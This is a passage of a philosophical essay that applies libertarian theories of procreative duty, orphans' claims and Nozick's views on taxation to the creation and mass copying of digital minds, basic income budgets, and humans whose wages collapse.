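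A libertarian could reply that adults have duties concerning babies without owing those duties *to* babies. *Equality and the Duties of Procreators* (Vallentyne 2002) gives two reasons to reject this. Someone who injures a baby owes the baby compensation, so she must have owed the duty to someone. She did not owe it to other adults, because the injury would still be unacceptable if all adults released one another from the duty.

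Another possible reply appeals to the adult the baby will become. Steiner and Vallentyne imagine someone who sets a bomb today that will kill a person who comes into existence tomorrow. They think it at least arguable that he wrongs her, even though she has no rights when he sets it. Similarly, a mother who underfeeds her baby might wrong the adult who later has to live with a stunted body. But if she lets the baby starve, there will never be an adult for her to have wronged. It is hard to accept that she could wrong someone by underfeeding her baby but not by letting it die.

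Libertarians cannot easily switch to the interest-protecting conception for everyone. It would allow other people to force a competent adult to stop smoking or join an exercise programme for her own good, and Steiner and Vallentyne know of no libertarian who has endorsed it. In 2002 Vallentyne proposed giving different kinds of rights to different beings. A doctor may give a four-year-old a vaccine she needs even if she objects, but may not give her a pointless injection, because that is against her interests. He normally may not vaccinate an adult who objects, even if she needs the vaccine.

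Vallentyne later combined the two conceptions in what he and Steiner call the *choice-prioritizing* theory. Under this theory, whether someone may do something to a person depends on her valid consent or objection, or on her interests if she has given neither. So a stranger may push her out of the way of a lorry she has not seen.

Under this theory, babies, competent digital adults, and digital minds that can suffer but cannot plan their lives all have rights. A libertarian who adopts it to protect babies can therefore no longer dismiss the last group for being unable to choose.

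### The procreator-pays rule

If a child has a right to a share, someone has to provide it. Steiner and Vallentyne argue that whoever deliberately creates a person must supply that person's fair share. In their example, natural resources are worth 60 units, and two adults, A and B, each have a right to 30.

Suppose A uses up 20 of his 30 units. A and B now have 40 left between them, but A cannot ask for half of that. He had a right to an equal *initial* share, and he has spent most of it. B still has a right to 30, and A to 10.

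Now suppose A instead creates a third adult, C. C has the same right to an initial share as anybody else, so C should have 30. B did nothing that would reduce his own share, so he keeps his 30, and A must give C all of his own units. A keeps his body and his power to work, but has no natural resources.

| What happens | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else arrives | 30 | 30 | – |
| A uses up 20 units | 10 | 30 | – |
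| C arrives by natural forces | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A deliberately creates C | 0 | 30 | 30 |

If C had arrived by chance, A and B would each have given up 10 units, as the first-comers did in the case of the newcomer with no maker. But because A chose to create C, B gives up nothing.

The rule is demanding for ordinary families. If two parents with 30 units each have one child, they owe it 30 and have 15 each left. If they have two children, just enough to replace themselves, they owe all 60 and have no natural resources left, unless they give the children other goods instead. The example leaves out childhood, so it is unclear whether food and school fees count towards the 30.

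Creators may also be unable to provide a fair share. If A had spent all his units before creating C, C would still have a right to one. Steiner and Vallentyne hold that everyone else then has a residual duty to provide it, but only if the creator cannot be made to, perhaps because he is dead or too poor. If B and C then divided B's 30 units equally, they would have 15 each.

In 2002 Vallentyne defended a similar rule on somewhat different grounds. He argued that the only special duty procreators owe to their *offspring* is to make sure the offspring have lives worth living. A higher standard would imply that parents wronged a child by giving her a happy but below-average life when they could do no better, even though she would otherwise not have existed. Adjusting the standard to what parents can afford would avoid this, but it would give the children of rich parents more valuable rights.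 This inequality is an objection to Locke's rule, at least for an egalitarian.

Vallentyne thought that procreators must cover the cost of their children's claims because they owe this to *other people*. Otherwise one person could clone millions of badly off people and leave everybody else to support them. On this view, other people can complain that the procreator has made them pay for his choice, while the child's claim to equality is against everyone from the start.

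Vallentyne extended his account to any being with moral standing, including sentient animals created in laboratories, so it would cover digital minds that matter morally. The account applies only to people who create someone voluntarily, so a woman who becomes pregnant through rape has no special duty to the child, and a man cloned against his will has none to the clone. Similarly, a woman would have no special duty to a digital copy of herself that a thief made from a stolen brain scan.

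Poor people would find it hardest to pay. Vallentyne replied that if they started with an equal chance and became poor through their own choices, the difficulty of paying is one more disadvantage of those choices. If they started with less than an equal chance, other people already owe them help, and the amount should reflect the cost of being responsible for children. An entitlement theorist who recognises no duty to equalise people's chances cannot give the second answer.

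### Whether everyone should share the cost

The 60-unit example assumes that B may keep 30 units whatever A does. Philosophers disagree about this assumption in a debate over what they call parental justice. They usually imagine an otherwise just society, where nobody is poor because of discrimination or theft, and then ask whether people without children must help pay for other people's children.

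The best-known argument against making everyone contribute to a newborn's share comes from Eric Rakowski. *Fairness, Costs, and Procreative Justice* (Elford, 2023) quotes his remark that "babies are not brought by storks whose whims are beyond our control". Rakowski thought that because particular people are responsible for a child's existence, it is unjust for them to make everyone else settle for less than a fair share. Paula Casal and Andrew Williams agree that, ideally, only the parents' share of resources should shrink.

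Serena Olsaretti replied that we can hold people responsible for their choices and still not know which burdens they must bear. If a reckless motorcyclist crashes and hurts herself, we might think that she should pay her hospital bill, but not that passers-by may leave her to die or take her motorcycle. To decide what she should bear, we need what Olsaretti calls a principle of stakes, which sets the burdens and benefits that should follow from a choice. She also thinks that Rakowski's argument begs the question, because whether non-parents end up with less than a fair share depends on whether a fair share already includes paying for other people's children.

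An opponent can answer that the motorcyclist mainly hurts herself, whereas parents impose costs on other people who had no say. Elford accepts this but denies that imposing such costs is always unfair. Suppose Abi applies for a job and Isobel then applies too. Isobel's choice lowers Abi's chances, but it doesn't treat Abi unfairly, since both had the same opportunity to apply. Similarly, if everyone has an equal opportunity to have children, sharing the cost need not be unfair to those who choose not to. Elford argues only that the case against sharing cannot rest on fairness alone and needs a further argument about which costs people should bear, not that everyone must share.

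If lightning burns down B's barn, B bears the loss, but if A burns it down, A must pay. Steiner and Vallentyne treat A's creation of a child, C, in roughly the same way. But A has not destroyed anything of B's by creating C. In this respect, creating a person is like applying for a job, which can leave a rival worse off without destroying anything he owns. C has a claim on B's units only if B's title to them was conditional to begin with. A right-libertarian who thinks it was not can conclude that B never has to pay for C, but must still explain why A does.

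Elford's argument also supports parents more than it does the makers of digital minds. It depends on everyone having an equal opportunity to do the same thing, which Elford admits is far from true even of parenthood. If only a few companies have the hardware to create digital minds, everyone else can fairly complain about paying for them.

Olsaretti also gives a positive argument for sharing the costs of raising children. Welfare states use each generation's taxes to support the previous one, so people without children benefit from other people's children. The principle of fair play holds that those who benefit from other people's costly cooperation should do their part, and Olsaretti concludes that non-parents should contribute to these costs. Casal and Williams object that most parents have children for their own fulfilment, not to benefit the public. *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs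 of Children* adds that children grow up to draw on the welfare system as well as pay into it, so their parents may not benefit the system overall.

A follower of Nozick has a more basic objection, because Nozick rejected the principle of fair play. He held that you owe nothing for a benefit unless you agreed to give something in return. In his examples, neighbours who take turns running a radio programme may not force you to take a turn because you enjoy it, and someone who throws books through your windows may not bill you for them.

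Patrick Tomlin proposed that children themselves should pay once they grow up, by contributing to a fund for the next generation's parents. He argued that we may sometimes charge people for benefits they did not request, if they need the benefit for an acceptable life, cannot consent, and cannot wait until they can. Magnusson illustrates this with a helicopter pilot who rescues trapped hikers she cannot contact, and then bills them. But nobody trapped the hikers on purpose. Magnusson points out that parents choose to create the need, partly because they want to be the ones who meet it. This difference seems decisive, and the same reasoning would rule out a company creating a digital mind that needs electricity and then charging it for supplying that electricity.

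In the most recent contribution, *Parental justice*, Hodgson (2025) rejects the starting point of the debate and separates responsibility for an action from responsibility for its cost. If you fall into a temporary coma and your neighbour pays for a taxi to take your child to school, you did nothing wrong, but you should still repay her. Conversely, people can knowingly make a choice without having to bear its full cost. Hodgson thinks we must first ask how just institutions would define the role of a parent. Since a society needs new members to survive, he regards replacing the population as a public purpose, and thinks citizens may vote to raise or lower the cost of having children to reach a suitable birth rate.

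This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that "you chose it, so you pay" settles the matter. It is less effective against an entitlement theorist, who denies that a majority may take B's property for a public purpose, however important. Hodgson follows Rawls in starting from just institutions, whereas the entitlement theorist starts from B's title to the property.

These disputes are about who should provide the child's share, not whether the child should go without. *Fair Play, Coercion, and the Costs of Children* also notes that most participants argue only about the cost of raising children, and assume that society should pay for whatever people can claim as adults. A digital mind that starts life as an adult has no upbringing to pay for, so under that assumption society would have to provide its whole share. The procreator-pays rule would instead require its maker to provide it.

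### An orphan whose parents left nothing

Suppose a baby's parents die without leaving any money, and no relative comes forward. Anyone who thinks that somebody must feed the baby has to show that the baby has a claim against people other than its parents.

Locke's rule about parents does not help an orphan. In the same chapter, he describes a father who sells or gives away his child to a man who then abandons it. A third man finds the infant and brings him up. Locke used the story to argue that the child owes most of his obedience to this foster-father, and did not say there whether the man had been obliged to pick the infant up. The orphan still has the right that Locke gave to all of Adam's children, to use the world to stay alive. A baby needs help to exercise that right, but the right does not depend on having rich parents.

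Nozick's proviso gives the orphan less. A baby alone in an unowned forest would die within days, so owners who ignore the orphan leave it no worse off than it would be if nothing were owned. The same is true of a digital mind that could not exist without somebody's computer. A strict follower of Nozick must conclude that feeding the orphan is charity, which nobody may enforce. If the parents were alive but poor, however, they could have gathered food for the baby in the unowned world, so owners who kept them off the land might owe the family something.

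To avoid this conclusion, a libertarian needs something like the residual duty. Everyone else must then provide the orphan's fair share of natural resources. A baby cannot do much with a piece of land, but a guardian could rent it out and use the money to hire a carer. Nobody would have to take the job, because self-owners do not owe anyone their labour.

The size of the share depends on which resources we count. Steiner and Vallentyne distinguish versions of their rule that equalise opportunities to use natural resources, all external resources, or all resources including people's own bodies and abilities. Under the last version, an orphan with failing kidneys would receive more money than a healthy orphan, but she would have no claim on anybody else's kidney.

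Suppose that a company creates a digital mind and goes bankrupt the next day, with nothing left for its creditors. The mind is in much the same position as the orphan, because its maker should have paid and can't be made to. If we reply that the mind is its maker's responsibility and not ours, we have to say the same about the orphan. The argument for the residual duty applies more directly to the digital mind, if it is a competent adult, because the people in Steiner and Vallentyne's example come into existence fully formed. Extending the argument to a baby requires the additional premise that babies have rights.

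On Vallentyne's account, creators have a duty to other people not to create someone when there is an unacceptable risk that others will have to pay, and they owe compensation if that happens. So if a reckless company spends its money and the residual duty leaves taxpayers with the bill, the taxpayers' complaint is against the company. Reckless parents can also leave taxpayers with the bill, and we do not let their children starve to discourage others.

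The orphan's case supports a minimum much better than it supports equality. People who think strangers must support an orphan usually have food, a home and schooling in mind, not an equal portion of the world's oil and farmland. They could consistently offer the bankrupt company's digital mind enough to keep running and look for work, but nothing more.

### Differences between children and digital minds

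Someone might accept a duty to orphans but deny one to digital minds by pointing to a relevant difference between them. An entitlement theorist has fewer differences to choose from than others. She can appeal to what people did, such as creating someone, making a promise, giving something away or abandoning it. She cannot say that a person has a title to something merely because he needs it or would be useful if he had it, because a rule that distributed things by need or usefulness would be patterned.

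*Family ties* pass this test, up to a point. Parents who love their children give them things, and a gift is a valid transfer. If a man leaves his house to his daughter and nothing to a digital mind he has never met, the difference is just under any historical theory. But his love for his daughter gives her no claim on strangers, and an orphan may have no living family at all. Family ties also don't excuse the maker of a digital mind from supporting it. If parents owe a child support because they caused it to exist, the maker owes the mind support too, because he caused it to exist just as deliberately.

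Locke held that parents must support their children partly because babies are helpless. A competent digital adult could support itself if someone hired it. For an entitlement theorist, helplessness alone does not entitle anyone to a stranger's property, but how the person became helpless can matter. A maker who starts up a mind that will stop without his hardware has made it dependent on him. A digital mind may need somebody's hardware for as long as it exists, whereas a child usually outgrows its dependence in about twenty years.

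Future contributions do not help the entitlement theorist much. A child's future taxes may be a good reason to invest in her, but she has not yet done anything to earn what we spend. The argument from contributions is also mainly about what non-parents owe to parents. And a digital mind might contribute more than a human does, and start on its first day.

Hodgson offers a version of this argument that does favour children. He thinks that even if robots did most of the work, we would still need new human beings to provide emotional support and to serve as judges and political representatives. Samuel Scheffler similarly suggests that our lives would lose much of their meaning without future generations of human beings. If these claims are right, existing people have a reason to subsidise births but not the creation of digital minds. But the claims concern what existing people need, so they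 do not show that a digital mind that already exists is owed less. They may also give less reason to favour births over faithful emulations of human brains than over robots, since an emulation might provide companionship.

*Replacement of the dying* is more promising. Suppose that 100 people divide the land equally, and that each time one of them dies a baby is born. If the dead person's land becomes available again, the baby can have it, and no living owner loses anything. A digital mind added to the 100 would instead need land that somebody is still using. An entitlement theorist can rely on this difference if she agrees with Steiner and Vallentyne that whatever people still own when they die counts as abandoned. If owners can leave everything to their heirs, as Nozick allowed, this land isn't available to the orphan either.

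Even then, the difference is between replacing someone and adding to the population, and both children and digital minds can do either. A baby born into a growing population adds to it, while a digital mind that starts up when another shuts down for good is a replacement. But a digital mind might last for many centuries without giving up its place. Steiner and Vallentyne leave open how to compare lives of different lengths, but are inclined to give everyone equally valuable opportunities over a whole lifetime. A mind that ran for 800 years would then receive a tenth as much per year as a human who lived to 80.

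## Mass-produced copies and a basic income

The residual duty costs taxpayers little when a bankrupt company leaves behind one digital mind, but it could cost them most of what they own if the company leaves behind a million copies.

A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional payment to every member of a society. No country has permanently adopted one, but *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) suggests that some form of it may become necessary if machines take over all or nearly all work. People usually propose the payment for human beings, but Shulman and Bostrom consider what would happen if digital minds could multiply rapidly and had at least as strong a claim to it.

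### How copies would use up the budget

Suppose 100 humans share a budget of £2,400,000 a year, so each receives £24,000. A human needs £12,000 a year to live, and a digital mind needs £100. These sums are invented, but the 120 to 1 ratio of living costs matches an example from Shulman and Bostrom, in which the energy that sustains one human for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year.

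If everyone receives the same stipend, 100 digital minds halve it, leaving each human with just enough to live on. In general, a stipend that starts at r times human subsistence falls to that level when there are r − 1 digital minds for every human. Each digital mind then still receives 120 times what it needs, so anyone who makes another copy can cover its running costs from the stipend. Copying stops paying for itself only when there are 23,900 digital minds and the stipend has fallen to £100.

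The government could instead spend the money where it does the most good. An official who wants to buy as many years of life as possible can get 120 digital years for the price of one human year, so she pays for every digital mind before any human. Once there are 24,000 digital minds, the humans get nothing. Faster minds put humans at a further disadvantage, because a mind that runs a thousand times faster than a human brain has a thousand years of experience in one calendar year. Shulman and Bostrom also think owners might routinely delete older minds to make room for newer ones, and a mind that would otherwise lose nearly its whole life has a great deal to gain from a payment.

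Rationing by benefit could also mean giving everyone an equal benefit, in which case each human would receive 120 times as much money as each digital mind. This protects humans for much longer than an equal stipend does, though not indefinitely. The table gives the yearly payment to each human, assuming that a digital mind under the "most life" rule takes only its £100.

| Digital minds | Equal stipend | Most life per pound | Equal benefit |
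|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £24,000 | £24,000 | £24,000 |
| 100 | £12,000 | £23,900 | £23,800 |
| 12,000 | £198 | £12,000 | £12,000 |
| 24,000 | £100 | £0 | £8,000 |

With 24,000 digital minds, the equal-benefit rule gives everyone, human or digital, two thirds of what they need to stay alive.

The budget might grow as well. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests tying a basic income to total output or capital, and copies that work would add to both. But the equal stipend stays the same only if each new copy adds at least £24,000 a year to the budget. If competition between copies pushes their wages down to their running costs, the copies will add almost nothing to it.

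If an entitlement theorist rejects the tax, there is no budget for the copies to use up, and no stipend for unemployed humans either. She could still accept a fund that people set up voluntarily with their own money, and its members could refuse to admit copies. Refusing them would not settle what they can claim from their creators, or from everyone else if their creators have nothing.

### How many digital minds there might be

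For the first of two methods in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, Shiller (2026) listed possible uses for digital minds, such as virtual friends, assistants, researchers and characters in simulated worlds, and modelled how many customers might adopt each. The medians for these uses add up to 4.82 million digital minds in 2030, 253 million in 2035 and 1.34 billion in 2050. The mean for 2050 is higher, at 12.1 billion, because a few unlikely scenarios contain enormous numbers. For his high figure of 91.3 billion, Shiller assumed that every use reaches the top of its range at once.

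Suppose there are ten billion humans in 2050 and the budget for an equal stipend is fixed. The stipend would fall to 88 per cent of its original value on the median estimate, 45 per cent on the mean and 10 per cent on the high figure. A stipend that started at twice human subsistence would therefore leave humans fairly comfortable on the median estimate, but just below subsistence on the mean.

For his second method, Shiller projected the world's computing power, assumed that some fraction of it would run digital minds, and divided that fraction by the amount one mind needs. The result depends heavily on that last amount. In his moderate scenario for 2050, 0.01 per cent of computing power could run about 2.3 billion minds the size of Llama 2 7B, a small language model that Meta released in 2023. If each mind needed as much computing power as he estimated for a human brain, based on the figure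 he used, the same share could run only about 3 million.

Shiller counted systems by observable traits, such as stable goals, a coherent personality and an ability to learn. He did not try to work out which would be conscious, so some might have no claim to a basic income. It is also unclear whether each should count as one recipient, since he assumed a virtual friend would run for only about six hours a week. He thinks a 95 per cent confidence interval for the total would span several orders of magnitude.

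His figures also leave out the minds that matter most here. He modelled minds that people make to meet customer demand, and he notes that the model does not cover free agents that reproduce by themselves. It also does not cover minds that people make to collect a stipend. If the stipend were £12,000 a year and a mind cost £100 a year to run, a maker would gain £11,900 a year from each copy that happily handed over the difference. Bostrom and Shulman warn that makers could engineer such consent, and that a single unusually compliant mind could copy itself into an enormous exploited underclass.

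Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people with relevant expertise, who were told to assume that the first digital mind would be created by 2040. The median answer was that within five years of that creation, digital minds would together have as much capacity for welfare as one billion humans. Caviola and Saad caution that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. The result is also only a rough guide to the number of stipends claimed, because a few very large minds could have that much capacity for welfare while claiming few stipends.

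### A creator who can pay for only one copy

Under the procreator-pays rule, creators should support the copies they make, so a basic income should not have to. In the 60-unit example, A had nothing left after he created one person, and B kept 30 units. If that person is a copy and A then makes a second, the second copy has the same right to a share as the first, but A has nothing to give it.

Steiner and Vallentyne consider only one act of creation, and they do not say how other people should divide a shortfall. On one reading of the residual duty, everyone pools what they have and divides it equally. With k copies, each person then has 60/(k + 2) units, which is 15 units with two copies, 5 with ten, and 1 with 58. With 58 copies, B has lost 29 of his 30 units, although he made none of the copies.

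Pooling in this way also rewards A for making more copies than he can provide for. After one copy he has nothing, but after the second he gets 15 units from the pool. It would make more sense to leave him out, since he has already given away his share. B and the copies would then have 60/(k + 1) units each, or 20 with two copies. But with 58 copies, B would still have only slightly more than 1 unit.

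On another reading, the copies can claim only enough for a decent life. If that takes 0.2 units for a digital mind, 58 copies need 11.6 units. A can provide these himself and keep 18.4, and B loses nothing. A has enough to support 150 copies this way. So when the numbers are modest, B stands to lose only if the copies can claim equal shares. If A makes thousands of copies, A and B together cannot provide even a decent minimum.

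B is safer if each copy makes only one copy of its own. A gives his 30 units to the first copy, which passes them to the second, and so on. Because every creator hands over the full 30 units, B keeps his own 30. But each creator ends up owning nothing. This is worse for a digital mind than for a human, who could still look for work, because a digital mind can't run once it has handed over its hardware.

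It may also be unclear who the creator is. Bostrom and Shulman think both the original developer of an AI and whoever causes a particular copy to exist must consider its welfare. Therefore, if a customer runs a thousand copies of a company's product and goes bankrupt, the company might have to pay before taxpayers do.

### Bonds, quotas and split shares

By the time anyone finds out that A is insolvent, the copies already exist. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that, before making copies, creators might have to post a bond large enough to meet their offspring's needs, or that the government might issue a limited number of permits.

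The bond makes the procreator-pays rule a condition of copying. A can make one copy if the bond has to cover an equal share, or 150 if it has to cover a decent life. A bond of £5,000 that earned 2 per cent a year above inflation would be enough for a mind that costs £100 a year and might run forever.

An entitlement theorist has reason to like this rule, because it protects B's holdings, but also reason to dislike it. A owns his computer, and copying a file onto it doesn't touch anything of B's, so ordinarily he would need nobody's permission. The best justification for the bond is that A's copying may cost B money. This fits directly with Vallentyne's view that people must not create someone if doing so carries an unacceptable risk of making others pay. Nozick also let people prohibit some risky activities, such as driving by an epileptic, if they compensated anyone the prohibition disadvantaged.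 By analogy, a digital mind that could never afford a bond, and so could never have offspring, might be due some compensation. A company that only lost a profitable product would have a much weaker case.

But copying puts B's property at risk only if the copies have a valid claim on it. On the historical reading of Nozick's proviso, a digital mind that could not have existed in an unowned world has no claim on strangers, so it does not threaten B's property. A theory that grants copies weaker claims therefore provides less reason to restrict their creation. A right-libertarian who thinks that A owes the copy support could still demand a bond for the copy's sake, but she would then have to say that A can wrong someone by an act that comes before that person exists.

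A quota is harder to justify. It stops a creator who would give every copy 30 units as well as one who would give them nothing, and a creator with a permit can still go bankrupt. B has no complaint about his property if A provides fully for all of his copies. B might fear that the copies will outvote him, but that is a reason to change the voting rules. If the copies would use up too much of some natural resource, a left-libertarian could support charging for it without limiting the number of copies.

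The creator could also divide his own share with his copies. Shulman and Bostrom suggest this for voting power, and the same rule for resources would leave A and his k copies with 30/(k + 1) units each. With 29 copies, they would have 1 unit each, and B would keep his 30. A historical theory can easily allow this, because A gives away only what is his. The rule would be especially natural if an exact copy of A were another instance of him and not a new person, a possibility that Shulman and Bostrom leave open. A would then have one share, however many instances of him there were.

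If each copy is a new person, though, it has the same right as B to an initial share, and 1 unit does not satisfy that right. Resources also differ from votes in practice, because a mind cannot run normally on a thirtieth of the electricity it needs, whereas having only a thirtieth of a vote does not shorten anyone's life.

All of these rules require somebody to find out who is making copies. Bostrom and Shulman think society would have to monitor privately owned computers that could house digital minds. To protect privacy, they suggest a digital inspector that searches a machine, reports any crime and then discards its memories of the search. An entitlement theorist would still have to explain why an owner who has made no copies must let the inspector in.

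### A machine that makes babies

To apply the parity test, Shulman and Bostrom imagine that people could pour garden debris into a biochemical reactor and have a baby every few minutes. At one baby every five minutes, a single reactor would produce about 105,000 babies a year. Raising them all to age 21 would cost around £24 billion, at the 2015 British estimate of £229,251 per child. Shulman and Bostrom expect that societies would restrict such machines, because some people would have children they couldn't support and would soon bankrupt any welfare system.

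The owner of the reactor that turns grass cuttings into babies may have bought it honestly and used his own cuttings. Hardly anyone would think this entitled him to run it all year and leave his neighbours to raise the babies. If we would require him to post a bond, we can require one from someone who makes digital minds at the same rate.

The test doesn't justify a bond for every digital creator. We don't ask ordinary parents to prove they have the whole cost of a childhood saved, and requiring this would stop most poor people from having children. A digital mind that wants one child every thirty years is in the same position as those parents. A fair rule would therefore depend on how fast someone creates new people, regardless of whether the creator is digital or biological. It might let everybody have a few children without a bond and require a bond for each additional child.

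An allowance for each individual would soon become unsustainable. A human child takes many years to grow up, but a copy of an adult can start copying itself at once. If every mind makes just two copies, the thirty-third generation alone has more than eight billion members. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think that sustaining a universal basic income would require regulating reproduction in the short run, whereas ordinary human reproduction would make this necessary only in the very long run. Either the allowance would have to cover a whole line of copies, or each copy would have to wait about as long as a human child before making its own. We would presumably impose the same wait on humans who came out of the reactor fully grown.

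### Copies whose creator cannot pay

Some creators will evade the rules. Suppose A spends all 30 of his units and then makes 58 copies without posting a bond. Neither the copies nor B chose this.

B should not have to pay until the copies have got what they can from A. A can still work, so a court might order him to repay B out of his future earnings. If A is a company, its shareholders may reply that limited liability puts only the money they invested at risk. That is a good reply to a bank, which knew about the limit when it made the loan, but a poor one to a copy, which never agreed to any limit. Under a theory that gives consent as much weight as Nozick's does, the shareholders who ordered the copying might have to pay out of their own pockets.

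Some copies may share A's responsibility. If A copies his own mind exactly, each copy will remember deciding to do it. Bostrom and Shulman point out that we hold people responsible for what they did earlier in their lives, and suggest that closely related copies might share responsibilities in a similar way. On this view, the copies of a spendthrift could reasonably end up with less than B. The argument does not apply to a mind that a company copied without asking it, and certainly not to a baby from the reactor.

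Copies like these are in much the same position as the orphan. Anyone who would make B help to feed the reactor babies should also make him give the copies at least a decent minimum, 11.6 units in total for the 58 copies.

With enough copies, B cannot provide even this. If a decent human life takes 2 units, he has 28 to spare, which will support 140 copies. The decent share rule lets him keep the other 2, so if there are 141 copies, either one goes short or all of them do. But they go short because there are too few resources for everyone, and A's insolvency doesn't make their claims weaker than other people's. The same would be true of the babies if the reactor ran for long enough.

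Digital minds have an advantage over babies in a shortage because they can be slowed down or paused. Shulman and Bostrom cite an estimate that, over a wide range of speeds, running a mind twice as fast takes about twice as much hardware. If that also holds at low speeds, a mind running at half speed would cost about half as much per year, and the income from B's 28 units could support 280 copies. B could also pause some copies and store them until someone could afford to run them, much as Bostrom and Shulman suggest storing early AI systems so that people can compensate them later. If we could safely put the reactor babies to sleep during a famine, most of us would prefer that to letting them starve, but we would have to wake them when there was enough food.

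## A human being with no property

Joan is a bookkeeper in her forties. She owns no land, house or shares, her parents are dead, and she lives on what she earns. Then digital minds start doing her job for less than she needs to live on. An entitlement theory protects what people own, but Joan owns only her body and her ability to work, and nobody will now pay her enough for her work to keep her alive.

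Half of humanity is not much better protected. The World Inequality Report 2026 estimates that the poorer half of the world's adults own about 2 per cent of all personal wealth, while the richest tenth own about 75 per cent. The average adult in the poorer half has about one twenty-fifth of the world average. Relying on property rights to protect humanity from the claims of digital minds would therefore protect owners rather than humanity as a whole.

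### How wages could fall below the cost of living

Shulman and Bostrom describe how Joan could lose her livelihood. People have a reason to build hardware and make digital minds as long as a mind's wage exceeds its costs. Suppose that keeping a firm's books pays £30,000 a year and that a digital mind can do it for £100 a year, including hardware. Whoever makes one gains £29,900 a year, so people make more. The new minds compete for the same work, which lowers the wage until it reaches £100 and making another is no longer profitable.

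Joan can then charge no more than £100 for the same work, so she would have to do the work of 120 digital minds to earn the £12,000 she needs. She could look for another job, as weavers did when factories took over their trade, but people could copy digital minds for that job too. As economists point out, two parties can gain from trade even when one of them is better at everything, but Joan's gain may be too small to pay for her food.

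The world could be rich even if wages were low. Shulman and Bostrom expect wages to approach the bare running cost of a machine as natural resources become the limiting factor. Because people can copy minds but not land, the owners of land and energy could charge more and more while wages fell. A farmer with a field wanted for solar panels might become rich. Joan would get nothing from the boom, and her food might cost more because crops would compete with solar panels for space.

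Joan's problem could arise even if the software had no experiences and no digital mind mattered morally. Shulman and Bostrom add that wages could also become too low to support obsolete digital minds. Suppose a newer model can do the books for £50 a year. The older digital bookkeeper, which costs £100, is then out of work for the same reason as Joan. Suppose also that it has the same moral status as Joan, that it owns nothing, and that its maker has gone bankrupt. An entitlement theorist has to decide what the owners of land and hardware owe to Joan and to the older bookkeeper.

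### Taxation and forced labour

Nozick's best-known argument against taxing people for Joan's benefit is that "Taxation of earnings from labor is on a par with forced labor". Essential Scholars' *Essential Nozick* (2023) presents it as an argument against Rawls. On Nozick's view, the taxes that Rawls's second principle of justice requires violate the equal rights in Rawls's first principle. If a surgeon works forty hours a week and the state takes a quarter of her pay for people like Joan, she works ten hours a week for them whether she wants to or not. Nozick saw little moral difference between this and ordering her to spend ten hours in a soup kitchen.

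Nozick supported the comparison with an argument about leisure, which Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2024) reproduces. One man works extra hours because he wants more goods, and another stops early because he prefers free time. If the state may not seize the second man's free time to serve the needy, Nozick asked, how can it seize the first man's goods? He gave the example of someone who enjoys films and must earn money for a ticket and pay tax on those earnings, while someone who enjoys sunsets pays nothing.

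One objection is that the surgeon can avoid the tax by working less, which a forced labourer cannot do. Nozick replied that other people deliberately threaten force to leave her with a choice between "paying taxes or bare subsistence" (quoted in Noah 2023, *Nozick and Taxation as Forced Labor*). He thought this distinguished taxation from other cases in which people have few options.

Joan also has few options, and bare subsistence is not one of them. Nozick denied that this alone would make her a victim of force. He described a worker, Z, who must take an unpleasant job or starve because of choices everyone else has already made. Nozick held that Z takes the job voluntarily if those people all acted within their rights.

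But then we cannot tell whether a choice is forced until we know who has a right to what. The surgeon is a forced labourer only if the state has no right to the quarter it takes. Her right to her pay might be conditional on her helping to feed Joan, much as the holdings Vallentyne imagined came with a condition in favour of a king. If so, collecting the tax would be no more like forced labour than collecting rent. The comparison with forced labour can't show that there is no such condition, because it holds only if there isn't one.

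The argument also applies to much less of the economy in Joan's world. Once wages have fallen to £100, almost all income comes from owning land, energy and hardware. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick counted the seizure of profits as a way of taking people's labour. A surgeon who saved for years to buy shares in a data centre could fairly say that a tax on the shares takes some of the hours she worked. But a farmer whose field rose in value because of the demand for electricity did nothing to produce the rise, so a tax on it doesn't take his labour.

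Scholars also dispute whether Nozick objected to all taxes. *Taxation, Forced Labor, and Theft* reads him as allowing whatever taxes a minimal state needs for its police and courts. If so, he has to explain why the state may force the surgeon to work for Joan's safety but not for her food. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy holds that his minimal state charges its clients for protection and does not tax anyone. It adds that he could have defended a tax for policing, since he elsewhere allowed people to cross someone's boundaries if they fully compensated that person, and the surgeon gets police protection in return. A tax to feed Joan would not compensate the surgeon unless feeding people like her prevented riots that would have cost the surgeon at least as much as the tax.

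### Need without a right

Nozick accepted that Joan's need was real but denied that it gave her a right to anything that belonged to someone else. Boaheng (2007) notes in *Nozick's Non-Libertarianism* that Nozick held that even dire need does not override property rights. He thought a right to life could not be a right to whatever one needs to live, because other people may have rights over those things.

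The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that the proper ground for distributing medical care is ill health. Nozick asked why doctors must serve those with the greatest need if barbers and gardeners may choose their customers. Medical care, unlike a haircut or a mown lawn, can save a life, but Nozick's point was that the importance of a need does not determine who must bear the cost of meeting it. It would be unfair to put the whole cost on doctors, but if we spread it across society, we still have to explain why the state may use other people's property to pay.

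Boaheng records that Nozick expected many readers to reject a view "so apparently callous towards the needs and suffering of others". Vallentyne mentions that a libertarian could soften the theory by accepting that the surgeon has a duty to help Joan and denying only that anyone may enforce it. Nozick's last book, *Invariances* (2001), divided ethics into several layers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he allowed a society to enforce only the layer he called the ethics of respect, which consists of negative rights. On this view, owners who ignore Joan can behave very badly without doing her an injustice.

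In *The Examined Life* (1989), Nozick called his earlier position "seriously inadequate", partly because it neglected how important it is for a society to officially express concern for its members. Salsman reports that Nozick also amended his view that taxation is equivalent to forced labour and came to endorse inheritance taxes. But he offered no new theory of property, and in a 2001 interview he said the rumours that he had deserted libertarianism were much exaggerated.

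### Catastrophic moral horror

In a footnote to *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick asked whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", and wrote that he hoped largely to avoid the question. Vallentyne finds that the book otherwise treats rights as absolute. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (2026) disagrees and argues that Nozick implicitly relied on a restricted conception of rights.

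Absolute rights are hard to believe in. Vallentyne imagines that one hair from your head would make an antidote for a thousand dying people. If your rights over your body are absolute, you may refuse to give the hair and nobody may pluck it. Most people reject this conclusion. Anyone who would allow the hair to be plucked should be at least as willing to tax surplus electricity to save a thousand people like Joan.

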